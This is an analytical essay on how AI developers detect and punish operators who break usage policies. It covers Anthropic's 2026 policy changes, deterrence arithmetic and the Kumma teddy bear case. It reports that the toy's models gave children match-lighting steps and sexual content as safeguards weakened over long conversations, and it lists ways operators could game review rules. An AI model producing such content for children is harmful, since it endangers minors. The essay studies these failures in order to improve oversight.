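Anthropic could afford to lose the contract itself, whose full value of $200 million was about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The standoff also helped drive a spike in usage that briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*. The more serious threat was the ban on business with defence contractors, which only a government could have imposed. A small operator that asked for different terms would have far less to offer Anthropic and almost no way to put pressure on it.

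The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for developers that sell to the US government. Under the majority's interpretation, the government can treat a developer's ability to train a model to refuse requests as a security risk, even when the developer uses that ability openly and for good reasons.

### Telling bending from renegotiation and evasion

An operator can depart from a rule because it thinks the rule fails in some cases, ask the developer to change it, or break it for profit and hide the violation. To an outsider, these can look alike for a while, especially if the developer sees only an unreviewed output.

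| | What the operator does | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bending | Breaks the rule where it believes the rule does harm or serves no purpose | Departures occur only in those cases and stop when the operator gets a permitted alternative |
| Open renegotiation | Asks for a different rule and follows the old one, or stops using the model, until it gets an answer | A dated request to the developer and no breach while it waits |
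| Evasion | Breaks the rule wherever this pays and conceals it | Departures follow revenue and continue after a permitted alternative becomes available |

Secrecy alone does not distinguish evasion from bending, since people may hide either. The pothole foreman sneaked out to do his repairs, and another city employee in DeHart-Davis's interviews lied to his manager about wearing a seat belt because he thought the rule was petty. An operator's stated motives are also weak evidence, since a company that broke a rule for money would have good reason to say it was helping its users.

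The pattern of departures from the rule is more informative. The health app's logs would show when it released explanations without review. The operator's story about worried patients would be plausible if nearly all the unreviewed explanations went out at weekends, when no clinician was working, but not if they went out every day or mainly to patients of the highest-paying clinics. Messages staff wrote before the developer started asking questions would also be better evidence than an explanation they gave afterwards.

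A developer could go further by removing the reason for the breach. When the Veterans Administration began to allow outpatient treatment, its doctors had less need to pretend that patients were awaiting admission, and one hospital's list of such patients soon shrank. A developer could similarly let the health app send a short, pre-approved message at weekends, telling patients when a clinician would explain their results. An operator that kept releasing full explanations without review might still believe that patients needed them sooner, but it would have to explain why it had not asked for a wider exception.

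An operator can also break a rule while asking to have it changed. If the hiring company asked Anthropic for permission to reject applicants without review and turned the feature on before getting an answer, the request would be renegotiation, but each unreviewed rejection would still break the rule.

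## How do developers detect violations, and does enforcement change what operators do?

If the company behind the hiring tool switched off its review step, Anthropic would probably not know within a few days, because the traffic would look much the same. It might find out if a rejected applicant complained or a former employee reported the change.

Forbidden content is easier to find, but in the best-documented case of a developer punishing an operator, which involved a talking teddy bear, the developer acted after an outside group reported the content.

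### What a developer can see

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Who is paying and, if it asks, what they plan to build | False answers; features the operator adds later |
| Automated classifiers | Whether a request or reply contains forbidden content | Whether the user is a child; whether a person checked the output |
| Account investigation | The system prompt and patterns across many conversations | Anything the developer did not store or that ran on another company's model |
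| Outside complaints | How the finished product treats people | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

An investigator can sometimes infer that no person reviewed the model's decisions from patterns that a classifier would not flag. Suppose the hiring tool ranks 500 applicants and then asks the model to write 480 rejection letters, all within a minute. No recruiter could have read the applications in that time. But the software might hold the letters until a recruiter has read them, so the pattern would be a reason to question the operator, not proof of a breach.

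Investigators often have no traffic to examine. This is usually true of models that Amazon hosts and always true of downloaded ones. Some business customers also negotiate terms under which the developer does not keep inputs and outputs after the model answers. A classifier can still screen each request as it arrives, but nobody can read past conversations. Operators often have good reasons for these arrangements. A hospital, for example, may not want a developer to store its patients' records. Developers therefore could not close all these gaps without harming privacy.

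Complaints can fill some of the gaps, but developers' terms can discourage people from testing products. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and AI products for families, raised this problem in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Meta's terms forbid overriding safety filters, but a tester may have to try this to find out whether the filters work for teenagers. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, prohibits users from misrepresenting their affiliation, although a tester has to pose as a teenager to see what a teenager would see.

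### The Kumma bear

In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, published tests of AI toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought four toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth could not hold an internet connection.

Kumma, a $99 talking bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, had the weakest safeguards. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and with that model it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it also discussed sexual topics in detail. The researchers raised some of these topics, but the bear introduced others, including role-play between teachers and students.

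The researchers thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. They were more concerned that the bear kept escalating after a single prompt. In August of that year, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models' safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a toymaker had some warning.

The other two toys deflected most of the dangerous or sexual questions. One, Miko 3, usually treated each question as the start of a new conversation, which made it duller but gave conversations less chance to drift into forbidden subjects. Curio, which makes the other toy, listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data. If that toy was using an OpenAI model, the difference between the toys probably came largely from what their makers had built around the model.

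Kumma's owners could also switch the bear to other companies' models through a web page. The bear's step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a model made by the French developer Mistral, so OpenAI's monitoring could not have caught them. When an operator combines several models, each developer sees only part of the product.

Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about toys that used its models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, which requires operators to "keep minors safe". It said it monitored for violations and gave companies tools to detect harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use those tools.

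OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*). An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company's rules against endangering or sexualising minors apply to every developer using its models, and that OpenAI monitors and enforces them (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*).

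The sexual conversations passed through OpenAI's model, but OpenAI announced no action until PIRG published them. OpenAI's classifiers may have missed them, or may have flagged them without anyone following up. Missing context may also have been a problem, because an explanation that is acceptable in a product for adults can be a serious breach in a toy. A classifier that processed only the reply could not have distinguished between the two products.

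Kumma soon went back on sale. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes tighter content rules and new safeguards that users can't change. PIRG tested the bear again and found it "better behaved". Combs (2025) reports that PIRG said FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit. FoloToy describes the pause in sales as its own choice and does not mention the suspension. It also says its toys don't rely on any single model provider by default, which would make losing one provider much less damaging.

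### PIRG signs up as a toymaker

In March 2026 PIRG tested whether developers would notice a new toymaker at sign-up. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG applied as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", a name that showed it planned to make AI toys.

*Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) quotes PIRG's finding that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" when it sought access to their models. They required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (NBC News) identifies the platforms as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's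 questions did not stop PIRG from building the chatbot on its platform.

Anthropic did not necessarily make a mistake by granting access, because its policy permits products for minors if the operator follows additional guidelines, and PIRG's chatbot was a test that no child used. Google's position is harder to defend because it forbids businesses to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose makers claimed to use its Gemini models. Some of those claims may be false, but a developer that had asked businesses about their products at sign-up could check the claims against their answers.

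Asking operators whether they plan to make a product for children has some value, even though they can lie on the form. R.J. Cross, who led the research, told Landymore that an AI company should want a list of everyone with such plans. A developer could then monitor those accounts more closely. If an operator denied making a toy and then sold one, the false answer would also be good evidence that it had evaded the policy rather than misread it.

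OpenAI replied that it has strict policies to protect minors, acts against developers that violate them and runs classifiers on its services. These measures apply after developers sign up, so the reply does not explain why OpenAI asks them so little beforehand. Cross criticized OpenAI and others for letting almost anyone with a credit card build chatbots for young children when the companies do not offer their own chatbots to children that age.

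PIRG also found that FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, although OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked. The advertisement may have been false or out of date. FoloToy could also have opened an account under another name or bought access through an intermediary. Anthropic bans using a different account to get around a suspension, but a developer that barely checks who is signing up will struggle to enforce such a rule.

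### What changed after the suspension

Kumma's improvement is evidence that public exposure and punishment together can change an operator's product. The suspension may not have caused the improvement, because FoloToy also faced terrible publicity and stopped its own sales at about the same time. Miko 3 also improved in PIRG's later tests, apparently without any suspension. It protested less when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could turn its chatbot off entirely (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Bad publicity alone may therefore be enough to make some companies change their products.

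Other toymakers do not seem to have learned much from FoloToy's experience. Two of the seven AI toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, a $120 panda, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. As with Kumma, the safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

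A year earlier, one of three toys had failed this badly. Neither sample is large or random enough to show a trend, and a toy's bad behaviour does not show which developer's policy its maker broke. But the failures were so similar that a toymaker who had read about Kumma would have known what to test.

Retailers removed some toys that developers had not stopped. NBC News found that a plush cat from the company Contixo, advertised for children as young as three, described historical atrocities in graphic detail. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Amazon was still selling the cat then, but it later removed toys from Contixo and at least seven other brands, after more than 150 organisations and experts had asked it and eBay to act. Amazon now requires brands to get approval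 before selling AI toys, Giella reports.

A retailer has an advantage over a developer because it can test the finished toy, whichever models the toy uses, and refuse to sell it before any child plays with it. However, a toymaker can sell through its own website, as FoloToy did, and the advocacy group Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few AI toys when it removed others.

Legislators in two states have gone further by temporarily banning certain AI companion toys. California will prohibit their manufacture and sale for four years from January 2027, and New York will begin a similar five-year ban in February. Officials can detect violations of these laws without seeing a toy's conversations, because selling a banned toy is itself a violation.

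### From "learn" to "suspect"

Anthropic's usage policy now lets it act on less evidence. The earlier version, which ConductAtlas quotes, allowed Anthropic to throttle, suspend or terminate access if "we learn that you have violated" the policy. The version in force since 12 November 2026 allows it to act if it suspects that a user may have violated the policy. The new version also adds two milder responses, warning users and limiting their access, as ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* partly records.

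The lower threshold could matter most for human review, where Anthropic will rarely have proof. Anthropic could not prove from the 480 rejection letters that the hiring company had skipped its reviews, but it would have enough evidence to suspect it. The change may matter less for operators with a commercial contract, which already let Anthropic act on a reasonable belief.

The longer list of responses resembles the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), where Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators should usually start with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. Their example rises from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. Most cases should end near the bottom, partly because companies know that the regulator can escalate.

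Anthropic's enforcement options range from a warning to termination, but it does not promise to use them in order of severity. It also has no equivalent of a small fine. Throttling is an imprecise substitute because it slows an operator's permitted features along with the forbidden one.

Starting with a warning makes sense when an operator has misread the rule. A small company that thought checking a sample of 40 applications counted as meaningful review would probably correct its practice if Anthropic told it otherwise. But a company that knows it is breaking the rule could skip reviews until it gets a warning. A developer can reduce this problem by reserving warnings for plausible mistakes and acting at once on serious harm. Few people would argue, for example, that OpenAI should have only warned FoloToy.

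Before escalating, the developer also has to find out whether the warning worked. OpenAI could check whether Kumma had stopped discussing sex by reviewing its traffic or testing the toy itself. If the hiring company replied that recruiters now read every application, Anthropic would have to ask for evidence, such as records of how long each file stayed open.

### Mistaken suspensions and missing figures

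Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Spending ten minutes on each case would have required roughly 220 people working six hours a day, including weekends. Many of the accounts were probably obvious spam or fraud that needed far less time, but Anthropic's investigators may still face the same pressure as Lipsky's frontline staff.

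Even a 1% error rate would mean that 14,500 accounts were banned by mistake. Acting on suspicion could raise the error rate unless Anthropic first warns or questions the customer.

The consequences can be much worse for a business than for an individual. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately* cites a *Tom's Hardware* report that the Argentine startup Belo lost access to Claude across more than 60 accounts after what it called a vague notice of a policy violation. The report does not establish that the suspension was wrong. But a company that does not know which rule it broke cannot fix the problem or write a useful appeal. It might also have to explain to its customers why their software stopped working.

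Anthropic has an appeals process, but its public pages differ on warnings. On one page, it promises a warning before suspension, though only in a narrow context. On another, it says it may warn, suspend or terminate. An operator therefore can't count on getting time to correct a mistake.

Outsiders can learn little about how developers treat operators from the total number of bans, because it combines breaches of several terms by accounts ranging from individual subscribers to companies. To judge enforcement against operators, they would need to know how many businesses a developer suspended, under which rules, how it detected the breaches and how many appeals succeeded.

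The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* is an academic project that scores developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, checked whether developers explained how they enforced their usage policies, gave users reasons for enforcement actions and offered an appeal. In the December 2025 edition, the average overall score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, although the researchers had changed the criteria. Developers disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release and what effects that use had. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a large number of bans reflects strict enforcement or many violations.

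### Would a court enforce the policy?

A developer could sue an operator as well as suspend it, but Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that such lawsuits would often succeed. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they argue that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights or most of its outputs. If so, a licence that restricts their use may have little legal basis. Developers could sue for breach of contract instead, but US courts sometimes reject contract claims that would recreate copyright protection. Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms.

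This argument matters most for open-weight models. If a company breaks the rules in a downloaded model's licence, the developer has no account to close, so a lawsuit may be its only remedy. Anthropic and OpenAI can stop serving a customer. They also have ordinary service contracts with their business customers, and a court might enforce a promise in those contracts to pay certain legal costs even if it rejected a copyright claim.

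A developer would still have to prove its losses from the breach. OpenAI could say that Kumma had damaged its reputation, but the damage would be hard to quantify. If the hiring company skipped its reviews, the rejected applicants would suffer most of the harm, and Anthropic might have lost nothing. Suspension is therefore the main threat most operators face from a developer.

### When compliance pays

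A simple calculation shows how strong that threat has to be. Suppose proper human review costs an operator $200,000 a year and a suspension would cost it $2 million. If p is the yearly chance that skipping the review leads to suspension, compliance is the cheaper choice when

p × $2,000,000 > $200,000

so p must be above 10%. The detection rate has to be higher if the developer does not always suspend the operators it catches, or if they can easily move to another model.

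| Situation | Detection rate above which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| Every detected breach leads to a suspension that costs $2 million | 10% |
| Only half of detected breaches lead to suspension | 20% |
| The operator can switch models, so suspension costs $400,000 | 50% |
| Switching is so easy that suspension costs $150,000 | No rate is high enough |

These figures are invented, but the last two rows resemble the position of a company like FoloToy, which says it doesn't rely on one provider. If a developer detected only one skipped review programme in fifty, a suspension would have to cost the operator $10 million to deter it from skipping the programme.

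Mistaken suspensions weaken deterrence too. Suppose compliance costs an operator $200,000 and a suspension would cost it $2 million. If the operator still has a 3% chance of suspension when it follows every rule, its expected cost rises by $60,000 to $260,000. Compliance is then less expensive than breaking the rules only if violators face more than a 13% chance of suspension, up from 10% without mistaken suspensions.

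The calculation assumes that an operator understands the rule and cares only about money. Even then, the operator has to guess the chance of detection, and a famous case like FoloToy's might influence that guess more than a million unpublicized bans.

Developers lose revenue when they suspend a customer, and Anthropic has told investors that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules. Extra questions at sign-up might also send some customers to a competitor. But a developer that ignores a dangerous product risks a scandal or a lawsuit. That risk was obvious once newspapers were writing about a teddy bear that discussed sex.

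The conflict of interest is likely to be greatest with large customers. OpenAI has a partnership with Mattel, which makes Barbie, and Landymore asked whether it would cut off Mattel as readily as it did FoloToy. There is no evidence that it would treat Mattel more leniently, and Mattel's first products under the partnership are not for children under 13. But small operators might take the rules less seriously if they believed that large ones got special treatment. Public works managers were more willing to break a written rule when their organisation applied it inconsistently.

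Anthropic showed in its dispute with the Pentagon that a developer can keep a restriction even if it loses a large customer by doing so. But that dispute was public, and Anthropic gained users during it. If a large insurer's staff were approving claim denials without reading them, Anthropic would have to spend money to find out and might then lose a valuable customer, and few people outside the two companies would know it had acted.

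## How can usage rules be written so that operators apply them as intended?

A developer can write a usage rule precisely, like a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or broadly, like a ban on "excessive speed." Legal scholars call the first kind a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared them by who works out what the law requires, and when. Lawmakers who choose a rule do that work before anyone acts. If they choose a standard, each driver has to guess what it means, and a court gives the answer only after the drive.

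A precise rule costs more to write than a general one but less to follow, so it tends to be better when many people face the same question. As an invented example, suppose it would cost Anthropic $500,000 to work out how much human review each high-risk use needs, and would cost each operator $5,000 to work out its own answer. A precise rule would then save money overall if more than 100 operators needed it. Anthropic has about 11,900 large customers, so the rule would save money if one in a hundred of them had a high-risk product.

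However, Anthropic would pay the $500,000 for a rule, while operators pay the cost of guessing what a standard means. A developer can therefore prefer a standard even when a rule would cost less in total.

Standards work better in court than in a usage policy. When a judge decides that 70 miles an hour was excessive on a wet road, other drivers can read the judgment. Developers don't usually publish their reasoning when they warn or suspend an operator, so an operator that learns what "meaningfully review" means may be the only one that does. Developers could inform the others with little effort by publishing short, anonymised accounts of past decisions.

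Precise rules can cover harmless cases and leave out harmful ones. For example, a five-minute minimum for each review would be too long for a one-page job application and far too short for an asylum file.

### Which rules do staff follow?

DeHart-Davis, who surveyed city employees about bending rules, also developed a theory of "green tape", meaning rules that work, as opposed to red tape. *Green Tape and Public Employee Rule Abidance* lists five features that should make public employees more likely to follow a rule: the rule is written down, it is a sensible means to its end, managers apply it consistently, it imposes no more control than necessary, and the people it affects understand its purpose.

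The evidence for writing rules down is fairly good. In *Written Versus Unwritten Rules*, DeHart-Davis, Chen and Little (2013) found support in two data sets for their prediction that written rules are more logically designed than unwritten ones and get higher compliance. Borry and colleagues found in two experiments and a survey of two local governments that writing a rule down and applying it consistently each increased compliance. But usage policies are already written, so developers have little to gain from the finding on written rules.

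Consistency is more useful to them. The UNC School of Government's *Green Tape in Organizations* calls consistency a matter of fairness and warns managers that routine exemptions for particular groups make employees question their worth. It adds that managers can still make exceptions if they recognise the drawbacks. Developers make exceptions for some partners and governments, and an operator that doesn't know about these exceptions may conclude that nobody enforces the rule.

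Anthropic sensibly waives review for favourable decisions such as paying an insurance claim. Few people need protection from an insurer that pays them, so the review would mostly be paperwork. But Anthropic doesn't extend the waiver to jobs or loans, and doesn't explain why in its policy. Plausible reasons are that advancing one applicant can push another out and that a loan can harm the borrower. If Anthropic stated such reasons, operators could use them to decide cases the policy doesn't mention.

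All these studies are about employees, whose managers can explain a rule in person and see at least some of their work. Applying the findings to companies that buy access to a model is an inference.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

The policy that took effect in November is Anthropic's fifth version since 2023, according to Rijo. Anthropic says it revises the policy each year in response to its models' capabilities and customer feedback. Most of the changes replaced one question that operators had to answer with a different one.

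| Change | Question it mostly settles | Question it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven named high-risk areas replace seven broad categories | Which decisions in a field count, such as setting shifts | Is the output a "recommendation" at all? |
| Six kinds of physical action join the list | Which machines need someone who can stop them | Could a fault injure anyone? |
| A list of exemptions | Whether general information or a fixed formula needs review | How similar must a product be to the examples? |
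| Automated publishing leaves the high-risk list | Whether an editor must check each AI-written article | Does the article hide who is behind it? |
| The blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting ends | Whether personalised messages to voters are allowed | Is the message misleading, and did the campaign track anyone to write it? |

Naming the areas a rule covers leaves operators less to interpret. An operator doesn't have to decide whether "employment" includes scheduling, because Anthropic lists scheduling. Anthropic also lists the physical actions covered: moving through shared space, applying force, controlling hazardous energy or materials, acting on the human body, controlling safety systems and running industrial processes. These actions count only if the hardware acts on the model's output without a person's approval, so a factory can avoid the duties by having a qualified person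 check each set of commands first.

According to Cornelißen, Anthropic says the duties have not changed and only their scope is clearer. That is hard to accept in the case of the hiring tool, because the 2025 version exempted dealings between businesses and the current one doesn't.

Anthropic also reworded the review duty. The earlier version, which ConductAtlas quotes, required review by "a qualified professional in that field". The new version accepts suitable training or experience where the law doesn't require a licence, and adds the word "meaningfully". Operators can now tell more easily who may do the review, but the new wording doesn't make it clearer how much review is enough.

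The disclosure rule became less precise. Under the old wording, a business that presented outputs directly to people had to tell them about the AI at least at the start of each session. Now it must tell them "clearly", and the rule sets a time only for chatbots. The change makes sense because a rejected job applicant, for example, never had a session with the model, but Anthropic could have named a moment that suits decisions, such as the message announcing the result.

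Exemptions can make a policy easier or harder to follow. In 2025 Anthropic rewrote its rules on law enforcement because their various exceptions "occasionally made it difficult to understand which use cases were permitted". The 2026 list could cause the same confusion because it is explicitly incomplete. Companies may also design their products to fit the list. For example, a company may relabel its ranking as an "internal summary" to claim the exemption, without changing what recruiters do with the output.

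Taking automated publishing off the list removes a duty instead of explaining it. A website that posts 300 AI-written articles a day no longer needs an editor to review each one under this part of the policy, although the bans on disinformation and on hiding an article's true source still apply. The change probably brings the policy closer to what many publishers were already doing, but nobody seems to have measured how many had editors checking every article. Withdrawing a rule reduces violations but doesn't help the readers of a careless article.

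Anthropic's political rules have moved from a precise prohibition towards a standard. Anthropic originally banned all lobbying and campaign content, which was easy to apply but covered too much. Users complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, so in 2025 Anthropic limited it to deceptive or disruptive uses and to voter targeting. In 2026 the company also dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting.

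A campaign consultant now has more freedom but must also decide more often what the rules allow. A letter that mentions a voter's home town is presumably fine if it is honest. One based on months of monitoring the voter's online activity would probably break the rule against tracking people without consent. A letter based on a consumer profile bought from a data company is harder to classify.

### Stating how much review is enough

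Anthropic's revision did a lot to clarify when operators must provide review, but little to clarify what that review must involve. The simplest remedy would be for the rule to specify how much effort review requires, as a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

Putting a number in a rule makes it easier to measure shortfalls, but does not ensure compliance. Researchers could tell that Swiss vets made only half of their required farm visits because the ordinance specified two a year, whereas nobody could calculate a similar figure for "meaningful" inspection. The contract for the WorkOpts job programme capped caseloads, but case managers had at least twice the permitted number of clients.

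The main objection is that no single number could suit all eleven areas. A developer could address this by specifying the calculation and letting each operator supply the figures. The operator would time some full checks, multiply the time per check by the expected number of cases, and show that it has enough reviewer hours. The staffing agency with four reviewers would fail this test before it launched the product. It could still cheat by timing its fastest recruiter on its shortest files, but it would have to put a false or misleading figure in writing.

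### Reducing review as evidence builds up

A developer could also require full review at first and relax it later. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued. For the next 400 patients, doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

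This puts the reviewers' time where the least is known about the product. How much the early stages can prove depends on how many prescriptions the doctors check. If they found no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the doctors notice every error. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for chemotherapy, so a developer could not use the same thresholds for every drug.

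The pilot began in October 2026, so it is evidence that a regulator will accept such a design, but not yet that the design is safe. An operator could also game the early stage by starting with its easiest patients, so that the first 100 cases would reveal little about the next thousand. Changing the model causes a similar problem, because the early cases tested the old one. A developer that copied the scheme should probably require a random or typical mix of early cases, set a maximum error rate for moving on, and return the operator to full review after a major model update.

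Anthropic's current policy has no such stages. If a product like this ran on Claude, the operator would break the review rule from the 101st patient, when patients start to receive prescriptions that no doctor has checked.

### Exceptions that operators can apply for

When a rule doesn't suit an operator, the developer can offer a legitimate way to get an exception. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program are similar to this. Customers who meet the criteria get adjusted safeguards, so a security firm can do authorised testing that the model might otherwise block.

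These programmes allow authorised security testing that the written policy already permits but automated systems would otherwise block. They don't excuse anyone from human review. Anthropic could create a similar programme for operators that want to replace full review with something else, as the operator of the health app with no clinician at weekends might. The operator would propose a substitute, show the substitute's error rates and accept a time limit on the exception.

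The best evidence for this remedy comes from outside AI, from the Veterans Administration's decision to allow outpatient treatment. Operators that apply for an exception also have to describe what they do, which gives the developer information. If many operators ask for the same exception, the rule itself is probably wrong.

The objection is that applications for exceptions cost both operators and developers money. A large insurer can assign a lawyer to the paperwork, while a three-person company may just break the rule or drop the product. Developers would need staff to judge the applications, and hurried staff might approve them without enough scrutiny, as tired reviewers do with rankings. Publishing each exception and its conditions, without the customer's name if necessary, would let small operators copy an existing one. It would also show competitors that a firm with an unusual feature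 has permission for it.

### Policies that software can read

An operator could translate part of the policy into a form that its software can apply. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues at IBM Research (2026) propose a format for this in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*. They argue that ordinary prose is too ambiguous for software to enforce or test reliably. They also found that meetings between lawyers and engineers easily produced policies too abstract to act on.

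In their format, each risk has a short file that a lawyer can read and a program can process. The sleep-coaching app from earlier might have a file like this:

| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A user describes poor sleep along with signs of a mental health problem |
| Reply cannot contain | A suggestion that the user has a particular condition; advice on medication |
| Reply may contain | General sleep advice; an offer to contact a clinician; details of a crisis service |
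| Type of reply | Polite redirection |
| Exception | MENTAL_HEALTH_ASSESSMENT |

The last entry names an alert that the software raises if a reply crosses the boundary. The app can then hold the message for a clinician. Baracaldo and colleagues also use the file to generate difficult questions and acceptable answers, which the operator can use to test the app before launch. The files include version information, which IBM needed when auditors certified its process for developing its own models. A record of versions would show an operator which products it had designed under an older policy.

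This format works well for rules about content but much less well for rules about human review, because it describes what a reply may contain and can't ensure that a recruiter pays attention. Other software can hold a rejection until someone opens the applicant's file, but it can't tell whether that person thought about the decision.

Someone also has to write the entries, and that person has the same discretion as the Dutch system designers who turned the law on student grants into a program. Developers could reduce differences between operators by publishing their own files for common products. They might hesitate, because an operator that followed such a file exactly would have a strong defence if something went wrong.

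### Putting the duty in law

Legislators can also impose duties on the businesses that use AI, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a developer that earns money from those businesses. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that such laws work better the more precisely legislators identify the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. For the hiring tool, there are two such parties, because the software company can most easily make the product hold rejections, but only the employer can give recruiters enough time.

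The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the provider of an AI system and its deployer. It treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The provider (the software company) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer (the employer) must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. Anthropic's policy does not divide its duties in this way.

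But "necessary support" is a standard, just as "meaningfully review" is. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so an employer could still give one trained recruiter 2,000 applications a day and claim to comply.

Legal duties can also be slow to take effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Businesses should check the current text before planning around either date. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Curl and Rozenshtein report that by March 2026 its provisions had been delayed until at least June.

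New York's experience with hiring algorithms suggests that a law in force can also achieve little if hardly anyone checks compliance. But a law can apply whichever model an operator uses, so operators can't avoid it by switching developers. It can also give rights to job applicants, who have no contract with Anthropic.

### A checkable version of "meaningfully review"

A developer could combine several of these remedies in one rule. For hiring, a checkable version of Anthropic's review requirement might read as follows:

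1. The software holds each rejection until a qualified reviewer has opened the full application and recorded a decision, with a reason that refers to something in it.
2. An application that nobody has advanced within 30 days of the closing date counts as a rejection.
3. The employer times its reviewers on 50 randomly chosen applications and uses the average to set a daily limit for each reviewer. The software holds any decisions above the limit until the next day.
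4. Every three months, the software company inserts 50 recommendations that it knows are wrong, stops them from taking effect and records how many the reviewers correct.
5. The software company keeps these records for a year and shows them to the developer on request, without applicants' names.

Without the second clause, an employer could interview the top 20 people and never formally reject the other 480. The rule also assigns each task to either the software company or the employer, so neither can assume the other is doing it.

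Operators could still game most of it.

| Requirement | How an operator could game it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Open the application | A recruiter opens files in bulk, or an AI agent does it for them | Comparing opening times with the timed trial |
| Record a reason | Staff paste the same sentence, or ask a model to write one | Checking a random sample of reasons against the files |
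| Daily limit | Reviewers hurry through the trial to get a higher limit, or log in under a colleague's name | Requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of planted errors during the trial; individual logins |
| Planted errors | The software company plants obvious mistakes, or reviewers learn to recognise them | The developer or an outside auditor chooses the mistakes |
| Coverage of the rule | The company renames its ranking a "summary" | Applying the rule to any output that determines the order in which people read applications |

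The planted errors are the most valuable part because they test whether reviewers notice mistakes, while the other records show only that reviewers completed the required steps. But with only 50 planted errors, the results are imprecise. If reviewers corrected 40, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to identify an employer whose recruiters approve everything, but not to rank two employers whose recruiters both review carefully.

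The rule is also expensive because it adopts the strict reading, under which someone reads every application. A developer might decide that this is too much and allow a measured sample instead. The developer would then be openly choosing how many wrongful rejections to tolerate, and every operator using its models would face the same cost. Each operator now makes that choice for itself.
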